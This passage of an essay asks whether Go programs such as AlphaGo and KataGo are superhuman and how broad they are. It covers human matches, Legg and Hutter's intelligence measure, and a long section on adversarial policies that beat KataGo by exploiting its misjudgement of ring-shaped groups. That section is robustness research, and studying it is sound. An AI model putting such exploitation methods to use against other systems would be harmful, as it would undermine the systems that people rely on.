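The match also exposed a weakness in the estimated win probability that Go broadcasts now constantly show. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the broadcast models gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of a two-stone handicap game. Professionals who started from the same position in practice had kept losing, and Shin lost the first game from it. The 99% presumably applies to a player who would play the rest of the game about as well as a top program, and Shin was given the handicap because he wasn't expected to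 play that well.

### From beginner to champion

Another measure is the time programs took to cross the whole range of human ability. This reflects how wide that range is, compared with the pace of research, more than how strong any one program is.

Grace starts from the first known Go program, written in 1968, and estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 at the latest. If they overtook the best players in 2017, they took at least 30 years to go from beginner level to beyond the best humans. The early figures are informed guesses from a Go programmer and a wiki for players, because programs rarely entered tournaments then and so had no ratings.

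Programs passed through the top of the range much faster. On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo gained about 1,700 points between the Fan Hui match in October 2015 and Master's online games around New Year 2017. During the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky joked that there was a time when programs were about as good as the best humans, "and it was a week in late January". Lee's win in the fourth game suggested that a week was too short. Yudkowsky conceded that there may be a wider stage than he had thought in which a program is partly superhuman but still has flaws a person can find and exploit.

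Most of the 30 years of work on Go programs went into getting from beginner to strong amateur. The gap between a strong amateur and the world champion looks enormous to human players, who may spend a lifetime trying to close it, but AlphaGo closed it in a year or two. That speed doesn't prove the gap is narrow, because DeepMind had a well-funded team and a new method.

### Distance from perfect play

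All of these measures compare players with each other. One could instead ask how far a player is from perfect, which would provide a standard that doesn't move. For that we would need to know what perfect play is, and game theorists distinguish three degrees of knowledge:

- A game is **ultra-weakly solved** if somebody has proved what the result will be when both sides play perfectly from the start. The proof need not reveal how to play. Hex, a board game about connecting two sides, is an example: mathematicians can prove that the first player wins on a board of any size, but on large boards they can't give a winning strategy.
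- A game is **weakly solved** if somebody also has a strategy that secures this result from the starting position against any opponent. Researchers at the University of Alberta did this for checkers in 2007, and the result is a draw.
- A game is **strongly solved** if somebody can give the result and a best move for every legal position, including positions that good players would never reach. Noughts and crosses is an easy case.

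Researchers have solved Go on very small boards, such as 5 by 5. On the standard 19 by 19 board with ordinary komi, the game isn't solved in any of the three senses. A komi of 7.5 makes a draw impossible, so one side must have a guaranteed win, but nobody knows which.

Go programs can only estimate which side is winning. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by a competitive player who blogs under the pseudonym tuesdaybornwhale, reports that a program on a home computer gives White a 60% chance of winning from an empty board when the komi is 7.5 and a 44% chance when it is 6.5. A perfect player would put the chance at either 0% or 100%, since every position is either won or lost.

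A superhuman player need not be perfect, and AlphaGo Master was not. It lost 89 of its 100 games against AlphaGo Zero. If each program played Black 50 times, Master lost at least 39 games with each colour. One colour has a guaranteed win under perfect play, so a perfect player would have lost no games with that colour. The same argument doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero was imperfect, because its 11 losses could all have come with the losing colour. But if Zero was perfect, Master must have played those 11 games flawlessly.

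If we treat the strongest program's preferred move as the right answer, as people sometimes do, we can't measure how far the program itself is from perfect play. Yudkowsky compared AlphaGo to a share price because, although it isn't perfect, a human who thinks they have spotted a mistake is probably wrong. Deferring to the program is sensible for most people most of the time.

Playing closer to perfectly isn't quite the same as winning more games, either. In the first game of the Seoul match, KataGo answered Shin's opening with an unusual approach move. Shin told reporters afterwards that the move may have lost about one point compared with perfect play. But it worked very well against Shin. Son reports that it made a month of preparation useless, and Shin never got the kind of game he wanted.

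### The human yardstick moves

The best human players now study with programs that are stronger than AlphaGo was. If this has improved their play, "better than the best human" is a higher standard than it used to be.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for such a change in two studies, from 2021 and 2023, which tuesdaybornwhale describes in some detail. The second draws on more than 100,000 professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers asked a strong program for its estimate of the player's chance of winning, from 0 to 100, after the move the human chose and after the move the program preferred. They then calculated

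decision quality = 100 − (program's move − human's move).

A move scores 100 if it is the program's top choice and 92 if it cuts the estimated chance of winning by eight percentage points. The study found that decision quality rose after strong programs arrived. Professionals also took fewer moves to reach a position that wasn't in the database, and the researchers concluded that AI had improved human play by making it more original.

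tuesdaybornwhale reads the same data as showing very little improvement. The 2021 study found gains only in the first 60 moves, and the 2023 study looked only at those moves, although a full game lasts about 240. Professionals play much of the opening from memory, using standard corner sequences called joseki. The blogger says that a typical tournament game calls for no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60. On this view, players have memorised the programs' favourite sequences and are no better at the part of the game that usually decides it.

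Minkyu Shin and colleagues had tried to rule out memorisation as the explanation for the gains. If it were, they reasoned, the gains should disappear once a game reached a position nobody had seen before, and they didn't. This would be a good test in chess, where every piece can affect the next decision. In Go, the corners hardly interact early on, so the whole board can be new while each corner is familiar. tuesdaybornwhale gives the example of a practice game whose position was no longer in the database at move 7. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

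The objection to the test is convincing, since a new combination of familiar corners doesn't force anyone to think afresh. The claim that later play hasn't improved is less secure, partly because of the blogger's own criticism of the measure. Decision quality measures changes in the chance of winning rather than points. In a close game, a one-point mistake near the start can lower a player's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points. Later, when one side is usually well ahead, the same mistake may barely change it. Players could therefore have become more accurate late in the game without much effect on their decision quality scores.

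Memorised openings can also make a player stronger, because playing strength depends on results. In the second game against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo steered into a long joseki that professionals associate with AlphaGo. According to International Business Times, the sequence settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves and under six minutes, which left KataGo less room to create complications. But Shin then had to protect his lead for more than 200 moves, which he couldn't have memorised.

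Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, thought that without ten years of learning from AI, a human would have struggled even with three handicap stones. This is one expert's impression, and it can't be tested. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) includes an estimate that the AlphaGo of ten years ago would need three stones for an even game with today's KataGo. If Shin needs only two, he may now be stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol. This inference is weak because it relies on three games and treats a program's handicap stones as equal to a human's, which Silver had warned against. A match between Shin and the 2016 version of AlphaGo would be a much better test.

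## Whether a program that loses to an odd strategy is superhuman

By 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, had beaten KataGo without a handicap by steering it into a kind of position that almost never occurs in ordinary games. Shin Jin-seo's remark that people cannot beat AI in an even game is still hard to dispute as a description of tournament Go.

**Superhuman** means better than every human at a stated task. For a game, this definition doesn't specify which strategies the humans may use. Let w(s) be the share of games a program wins against a person who uses strategy s.

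- On the *average-case* reading, a program is superhuman if it wins more than half of its games against the best players when they play their normal game.
- On the *worst-case* reading, w(s) must be above one half for every strategy s that a person could carry out.

The worst-case reading is stricter, because the champions' normal game is only one of the strategies it covers.

### The attack on KataGo

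In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI describes the Go program KataGo as even stronger than AlphaGo. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. They were looking for an **adversarial strategy**, which is play designed to exploit one opponent's weakness rather than to be good in general. Like any player, the attacking program could only place a stone or pass on its turn. It could also use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, which anyone with a copy of KataGo can do.

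KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. The attacker played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker that starts from random play would lose every game to a top program, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search further. They estimate that the training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

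Their first attacker won on something close to a technicality. KataGo had trained under computer rules that give a player no credit for territory with stray enemy stones in it, even if those stones are doomed. The attacker got KataGo to pass while such stones were still on the board, then passed too and won on the count. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost every game.

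The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program. The new attacker exploited a much deeper flaw, winning by capturing large groups of KataGo's stones that formed a closed ring.

Researchers measure KataGo's search in *visits*, which correspond roughly to the simulations in AlphaGo's search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits per move. At 4,096 visits, the attacker beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo had ten million. A search of ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

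More search therefore helps KataGo, but not enough to remove the weakness. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each the last position where a correct move would have saved the game. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

### Why large rings cause trouble

In the games that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, often until one move before. A human at KataGo's usual level would easily have seen the danger. The researchers' Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have seen it.

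David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested in an online discussion that the attack works because the network may miscount the liberties of a group that forms a ring. A group's *liberties* are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. The network could count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, which works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, however, the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a group about to be captured looks safe.

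Wu had some evidence for this. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept its other important features, KataGo's misjudgement went away. He was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo had little opportunity to learn a better method from its own games.

### Other programs, and a human attacker

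Wang and colleagues also ran their attacker, without further training, against two other strong programs, and it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These scores are low, but the attacker was predicting its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. One of the researchers pointed out in the same discussion that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 in the world.

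Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and did far better using it without a computer's help. On the KGS server he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo run by somebody outside the team. He then gave that program three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. A professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used the strategy against several more programs.

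Pelrine's wins against KataGo are stronger evidence on whether it is superhuman than the attacking program's 97.3% win rate. A program that loses to another program may still be better than every human. But under the worst-case reading, a superhuman program can't lose to a person, as KataGo did to Pelrine.

### A novice beats the program that beats KataGo

The attacking program beat KataGo even though it is a weak Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, tested this by playing against it, and won by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 points as White. The program also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

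The test was imperfect because the attacker predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo, as the project's web page *Human games* acknowledges. The researchers doubted that a better model of Wang would have made much difference, because the attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

"Beats" is therefore not *transitive* here. In a transitive relation, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The results instead form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors:

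1. The attacker beats KataGo.
2. KataGo beats top professionals.
3. Top professionals beat novices.
4. A novice beats the attacker.

No set of ratings can reproduce this cycle of wins, because each player would need a higher rating than the next, and the attacker would end up rated above itself. The Elo formula shows how far off a single scale would be. The attacker's 97.3% score corresponds to a lead of about 620 points over KataGo. Wang and colleagues put KataGo, with less search than it had in those games, more than 600 points above the top-ranked human. On those ratings, the attacker should lose to that human about once in a thousand games, and almost never to a novice.

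Ratings remain useful among players who all try to play good Go. The researchers used them to estimate KataGo's strength. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, and worked out KataGo's rating through a chain of comparisons between programs. That calculation depends on transitivity, which their own attacker violates, but the assumption is still reasonable here because every program in the chain plays more or less normal Go.

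Game theorists have a separate measure for the weakness that ratings miss. A player's *exploitability* is

max u(s) − v,

where u(s) is the average result that an opponent gets with strategy s, the maximum is over all possible strategies, and v is the result that perfect play guarantees. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, v is one half. The attacker's score means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 0.47, when the highest possible value is 0.5. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for a game as large as Go. An attack can only show that a program is at least this exploitable, and a failed attack doesn't show that the program is safe.

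### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with dangerous rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions with even modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against one of the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

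Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which they tested in two later versions of KataGo. For the second, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. Each program in the table faced an attacker they had trained against it.

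| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

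All of these attackers won by capturing rings, which differed in size, position and contents. Tseng and colleagues found that people could handle the variations easily, but a program that had learned to deal with one kind of ring often failed against another. The May 2024 version did worse than its predecessor at both settings, but it faced a different attacker, so the figures don't show that KataGo had become easier to beat.

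KataGo had weaknesses besides rings. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. This attack worked less well as KataGo searched further. A human expert also carried out several of the new attacks by hand.

The defences partly worked. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games, given enough search. A new attacker won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, this version was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to a version of KataGo that had not had this training when both used 4,096 visits.

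The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. He blamed the way convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points, but a network without that restriction had the same weakness. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that only faces an equally strong opponent with the same style of play has little incentive to explore strange positions. Wu's point that rings are rare fits that explanation well.

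### KataGo in 2026

Tseng and colleagues attacked versions of KataGo dating up to May 2024. The July 2026 match in Seoul is more recent, but it tested KataGo's normal play. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, Shin secured his advantage in the second game with an attack that cut a large White group in two. The Korea Times reported that in the third game he concentrated on territory and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. Shin won by playing good Go with a handicap in his favour, whereas Pelrine had used a trick to win without a handicap, and even after giving one.

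The first game shows how strong KataGo's normal play is. Shin started 18 points ahead and was an estimated 28.8 points behind when he resigned, Son reported. KataGo had gained about 47 points on the best player in the world, which is good evidence that it is superhuman on the average-case reading.

The match adds little to what was known in 2024 about KataGo's worst-case play. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations per move. If these are what researchers call visits, the amount of search was between two settings at which an attacker had beaten the May 2024 version in 75% and 56% of games. Two more years of training may have made KataGo less vulnerable, but we can't tell from Shin's games.

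Shin noticed a more ordinary weakness. He told reporters that KataGo is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks even when behind. A human who needed to make up 18 points might gamble on a complicated fight.

### The dispute over the word

A user called Taran explained the attack in a LessWrong forum post titled *Go has been un-solved*. Readers objected that nobody had solved Go in the technical sense, so Taran renamed the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* and wrote in the subtitle that strong human players beat the strongest AIs. The new title relies on the worst-case reading of "superhuman".

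In *David beats Go-liath* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, wrote that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied on huge amounts of data. He also quoted Stuart Russell, a co-author of the attack paper, who told the *Financial Times* that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". The attack paper's title nevertheless calls the programs superhuman.

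Marcus treats whether KataGo can be beaten and whether it understands Go as one question. Pelrine's wins show that it can be beaten, but they are only indirect evidence about whether it understands Go, which is closer to Searle's question. They do suggest that KataGo had learned something that matches the real capture rule in almost every position but fails on large rings. A child who made this mistake would seem to have misunderstood the rule, but most people would still say the child understood a good deal about Go.

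People who defend the label "superhuman" usually point to how the programs perform in normal play. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* quoted Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the attacks, said that his team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu and Gleave agree about what the programs can do, and most of the remaining disagreement is about what "superhuman" should mean when used without a qualifier.

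Some readers of Taran's post thought it was misleading to say that humans had beaten KataGo, because a computer had found the strategy, at considerable expense, and people had only carried it out. But Shin and every other leading professional also learn from computers, and nobody discounts their wins for it. The objection is more convincing when it concerns how the attacker trained. One reader imagined a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen that an attacker could play millions of times. The attacker might well find a line that beats Carlsen too, and nobody has tried this with a human champion. However, a real champion would presumably notice the trick after a loss or two and adapt, while KataGo plays the same way until somebody retrains it.

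### What each reading commits its holder to

On the average-case reading, a program can be superhuman even if an amateur beats it in 14 games out of 15. This reading also depends on whose play counts as normal. Wu's estimate of fewer than one game in a thousand applies when neither player is trying to create a ring, and Pelrine could create one almost at will. A student reviewing ordinary games with KataGo can therefore rely on the estimate more safely than someone betting on KataGo against a well-prepared opponent. If enough players adopted the trick, it would become part of normal play, and KataGo could stop being superhuman without any change to the program.

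KataGo came out in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its flaws before they did. But the flaws were there all along, so on the worst-case reading KataGo was never superhuman, even while it was beating everyone. A long series of wins can't establish that a program is superhuman on this reading, because the next opponent might find another flaw.

Taken literally, the worst-case reading is also too strict. A person who has once beaten a program that always replies to the same moves in the same way can win again by repeating the game. There may also be winning strategies that a person could carry out but nobody could find. Only near-perfect play would be safe from every such strategy, and no one expects that from a program or a champion.

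Tseng and colleagues offer a more practical standard, *human-robustness*. Suppose an all-knowing observer picks moments in a game and asks a person of ordinary skill to choose the program's moves at those moments. The program is not human-robust if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. A human-robust program may lose to a stronger player, but not through blunders that an ordinary player would avoid. The standard also has to specify which opponents the program will face. Every version in the table fails, because an amateur could save the threatened rings virtually every time.

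This standard compares a program's worst moments with a person's ordinary ones. The comparison is sensible for somebody deciding whether to leave a program unsupervised, though it may seem unfair to the program, because they want to know whether the program will make mistakes that the person it replaces would not have made.

Neither team attacked AlphaGo. In the closest test, other researchers trained an attacker against a copy of its successor, AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when the copy didn't search and 65% when it had 800 visits per move. They estimated that the copy's strength at 800 visits was between that of the 300th-best human player and slightly above that of the best, so the result is weak evidence about AlphaGo at full strength. Wu also tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which all learned in much the same way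 as AlphaZero, and found that the programs' evaluations of these positions were badly wrong.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned in a similar way, probably had the same weakness. This is less clear for the early versions, which learned partly from human games. The version that beat Fan Hui also judged positions by quickly playing them out to the end, which might have revealed that a ring of stones was about to be captured. AlphaGo's match results support calling it superhuman in normal play. On the worst-case reading, the failures of similar programs make the label doubtful, but nobody has tested AlphaGo itself.

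## Where one domain ends and how breadth is measured

People call AlphaGo narrow because it does only one thing. To check this, we need to know what counts as one thing. That is hard to say even for Go, which people play on boards of several sizes and under several sets of rules.

### Small changes to Go

Someone who plays Go on the full 19 by 19 board can play sensibly on a 13 by 13 board at once, but AlphaGo couldn't because its networks accepted only 19 by 19 grids. DeepMind would have had to build and train new networks for the smaller board.

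A different komi leaves the legal moves unchanged, so AlphaGo could have played a game with a komi of 0.5, but its estimates of who was winning would have been wrong. If White finishes three points behind before komi is added, White wins with a komi of 7.5 and loses with a komi of 0.5. DeepMind had trained the value network only for 7.5, so its estimate would have been the same in both cases. The 2015 version's quick playouts could have been scored with the right komi, but they made up only half of each evaluation.

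The scoring rule makes a subtler difference. AlphaGo's matches used Chinese rules, a form of *area scoring*, which counts stones on the board as well as the empty points they surround. Japanese rules use *territory scoring*, which counts only surrounded empty points and captured stones. The two methods usually produce the same winner. But when nothing of value is left to play, placing a stone inside one's own territory doesn't change the score under area scoring, while it loses a point under territory scoring. AlphaGo Zero was trained under area scoring, so its training didn't penalize such moves. Under Japanese rules, one of these moves could lose the game for a player leading by half a point.

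KataGo can handle all three changes. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) describes varying its practice games at random. For most of the training, half the games were on the full board and the rest on boards from 9 by 9 to 18 by 18. The komi was usually close to 7, but occasionally far from it. He also varied which of two versions of the rule against repeating a position applied, and whether players could capture their own stones. The network receives the komi, the rules and a grid marking which points are on the board as inputs, so one network covers every combination. These games all used area scoring, but Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's later training also included territory scoring.

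| Change | AlphaGo | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller board | Could not play | Trained on every size from 9 by 9 up |
| Different komi | Could play, but would misjudge positions | Receives the komi as an input |
| Territory scoring | Could play, but might waste points at the end | Later versions trained on it |

Wu thought the extra variety very likely had little effect on how fast KataGo learned or how strong it became. DeepMind could therefore probably have made AlphaGo more flexible without slowing its training or weakening its play much, but a match against Lee Sedol didn't require it. It is less certain how well KataGo plays the variants, because all the strength tests in Wu's paper used the full board and a komi of 7.5.

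Based on these cases, two tasks can be treated as one domain if a player who is good at one is also good at the other without further training. By this test, Go with a komi of 7.5 and Go with a komi of 0.5 are one domain for a person but two for AlphaGo.

We can't compare the breadth of two players if we draw domain boundaries differently for each. Suppose DeepMind had trained a second network for a komi of 0.5 and packaged it with the first. The package would cover two domains by AlphaGo's boundaries, while a person who can adjust to any komi would cover only one by their own, so the less flexible player would count as broader.

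We need to fix a domain's boundaries in advance, and people usually base them on human skills. Go counts as one domain largely because a person who learns one version can play the others. By that standard, AlphaGo doesn't cover even the whole domain of Go, since it could properly play only one version.

### Does AlphaGo play Go at all?

Some philosophers would say that Go is more than a board and a set of rules. In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Lyre (2019) considers an argument based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's account of rules. On this account, a rule exists only where a community follows it and corrects mistakes, because any finite set of examples fits many different rules.

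Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates a copy of part of England that lasts two minutes. A man in it does exactly what an English mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. On Lyre's reading, the man isn't calculating, because he doesn't belong to any practice of mathematics. If games depend on shared practice in the same way, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it has no part in the public practice of Go.

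Lyre partly replies to this himself. Unlike the word "tree", which refers to something outside language, a Go stone doesn't refer to anything outside the game. Its meaning in the game is the role the rules give it, and a program can learn that role. He also calls Wittgenstein's view of rules radical and controversial.

The two-minute man is a poor comparison for AlphaGo, because AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in public under agreed rules, and anyone watching could have objected to an illegal move. Lyre grants that translation programs have an indirect connection to social practice, because they learn from texts that people wrote. The early versions of AlphaGo learned from games that people played, so they also seem to qualify, although Lyre says that none of DeepMind's Go programs has such a connection. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so it wouldn't qualify. It would then be further from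 playing Go than the weaker programs it beat, which is odd but not contradictory.

Lantz, in *how to play a game*, gives a different reason for doubt. Someone who follows a card printed with the best instructions for blackjack is playing blackjack, but the card isn't. In his view a strategy can't play a game, because it is players who use strategies. If AlphaGo is like the card, then Lee Sedol was playing against DeepMind's team rather than against AlphaGo.

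These doubts matter if "Go" means everything Go players do together, including teaching, reviewing games and agreeing on which stones are dead. AlphaGo did very little of that. Claims about its playing strength concern a smaller domain, winning games under fixed rules. The match results are evidence about that domain whether or not we say AlphaGo was "playing".

### A general method and a general system

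Loukides and Lorica, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that AlphaGo's software couldn't master chess but that the same general approach probably could. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, proved them right with AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by one method. AlphaZero used the same network architecture and settings for all three games, except for the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In 100 games of shogi against Elmo, a champion program, it won 90 and lost eight.

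However, the researchers trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The copies differed in their inputs and outputs as well as in what they had learned.

| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids that describe a position | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves the network can represent | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Self-play games in training | 21 million | 44 million | 24 million |
| Training time | 34 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |

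*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. In fact, it can't play Go at all, for the same reason AlphaGo couldn't play chess.

AlphaZero also needed the rules of each game, which its search used to work out the position after each imagined move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement in a successor called MuZero, which has three learned parts:

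1. A *representation function* turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. A *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. A *prediction function* takes a hidden state, suggests moves and estimates the final result.

MuZero looks ahead by searching through hidden states instead of consulting the rules. The hidden states don't have to resemble a board, since MuZero is trained only to predict moves, results and rewards accurately. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned 57 Atari video games. Something outside MuZero still had to apply the rules in the real games to produce the results it learned from. The method also needed somewhat different settings for video games, and it doesn't directly cover games with hidden information,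 such as poker.

"General" can therefore describe either a method or a system. Engineers can use a *general method* to train systems for many tasks, while a *general system* can do many tasks without retraining. Engineers used MuZero's method to train systems for 60 games, but each trained system played only one.

Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AlphaZero narrow AI because it has to train for each game and can't carry its skill from one to another. Lyre calls Deep Blue narrow but describes AlphaZero as "potentially generalizable". Both can be right, because Rathi is talking about the trained program and Lyre about what the method could learn.

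An engineer could put AlphaZero's three networks in one box, with a switch that selects the right one for the game being played. The box would play three games, so by a simple count it is a broader system than any one of the networks. But Loukides and Lorica argue that "a pile of narrow intelligences" never adds up to a general one, because general intelligence depends on how abilities work together. The box is good enough for someone who only wants to play those three games, but it has no head start in learning a fourth, such as xiangqi (Chinese chess), while a person who knows chess and shogi does.

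### How many domains is Go?

A simple count of domains also depends on how finely we divide them. Go teachers often treat openings, life-and-death problems (whether a group of stones can survive) and endgames as separate skills. A player can be good at one and poor at another, so we could reasonably count Go as three domains.

Whether AlphaGo is broader than an imaginary program that plays chess and shogi superbly but can't play Go depends on how we divide the domains. If we count Go, chess and shogi as one domain each, AlphaGo covers one and the other program covers two. If we divide Go into its three parts and leave the other games whole, AlphaGo covers three and the other program still covers two. Dividing chess and shogi in the same way would put the other program ahead again, but the games themselves give us no basis for choosing how finely to divide each one. Both programs cover only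 a tiny share of all board games.

Even the claim that AlphaGo covers all three parts of Go depends on the standard used to judge its play. AlphaGo tends to give up points when it is safely ahead, which is good endgame play if the aim is to win but poor if the aim is to score as many points as possible.

KataGo trained on 11 board sizes, with two rules about repetition and two about self-capture, which makes 44 versions of Go. With the 13 komi values from 4 to 10 in half-point steps, there are 572. These versions are so similar that they should count for much less than 572 unrelated games, but a simple count would make KataGo about 190 times as broad as AlphaZero, which learned three games.

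### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid hand-made lists by including every task that a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In a game, the opponent is part of the environment.
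- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Here we can put it on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
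- **Σ** adds up the results over all computable environments.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor. 13 by 13 Go and 19 by 19 Go are each environments with their own weight, so nobody has to decide whether they are separate domains.

Suppose there are only three environments: a game of choosing the better of two buttons, noughts and crosses, and Go against a professional. We can compare AlphaGo with a versatile learner that is poor at Go. The complexities here are invented and much too small for real environments.

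| Environment | K | Weight | AlphaGo's V | Versatile learner's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Noughts and crosses | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Go | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.1 |

AlphaGo scores 1/32, or about 0.03. The versatile learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.33, so it is more than ten times as intelligent by this measure. In the full sum, AlphaGo would presumably score very low with any ordinary reference machine, because it scores nothing in nearly all the simple environments, which carry the most weight. The measure is therefore consistent with calling AlphaGo weak AI.

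One objection is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the measure is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable alternative, such as Leonid Levin's version, which also takes running time into account.

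The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. An earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, says that we can pick any one, because changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But K is in the exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Suppose that another machine has a very short code for Go, so that K is 1 for Go, 5 for the two buttons and 6 for noughts and crosses. AlphaGo now scores 0.5 and the versatile learner about 0.09, so changing the machine has reversed their ranking.

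Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this problem extends beyond toy examples. For any computable way of behaving, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. Roughly speaking, that machine gives most of the weight to environments that stop giving reward as soon as the agent behaves differently. AlphaGo is a computable way of behaving, so on some machine its intelligence score is close to the maximum. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter designed to do well in all computable environments, can score close to the minimum if the machine is badly chosen.

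*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the universal machine with the fewest internal states. This would rule out a machine built to favour AlphaGo, but there is no obvious reason the smallest machine should give sensible weights to the tasks we care about.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's formula as one of a family in which each environment can have any non-negative weight. A hand-made list of domains also fits this pattern, with a weight of 1 for each domain on the list and 0 for everything else. Choosing a reference machine is then another way of choosing the list, though it is harder to see what has been chosen.

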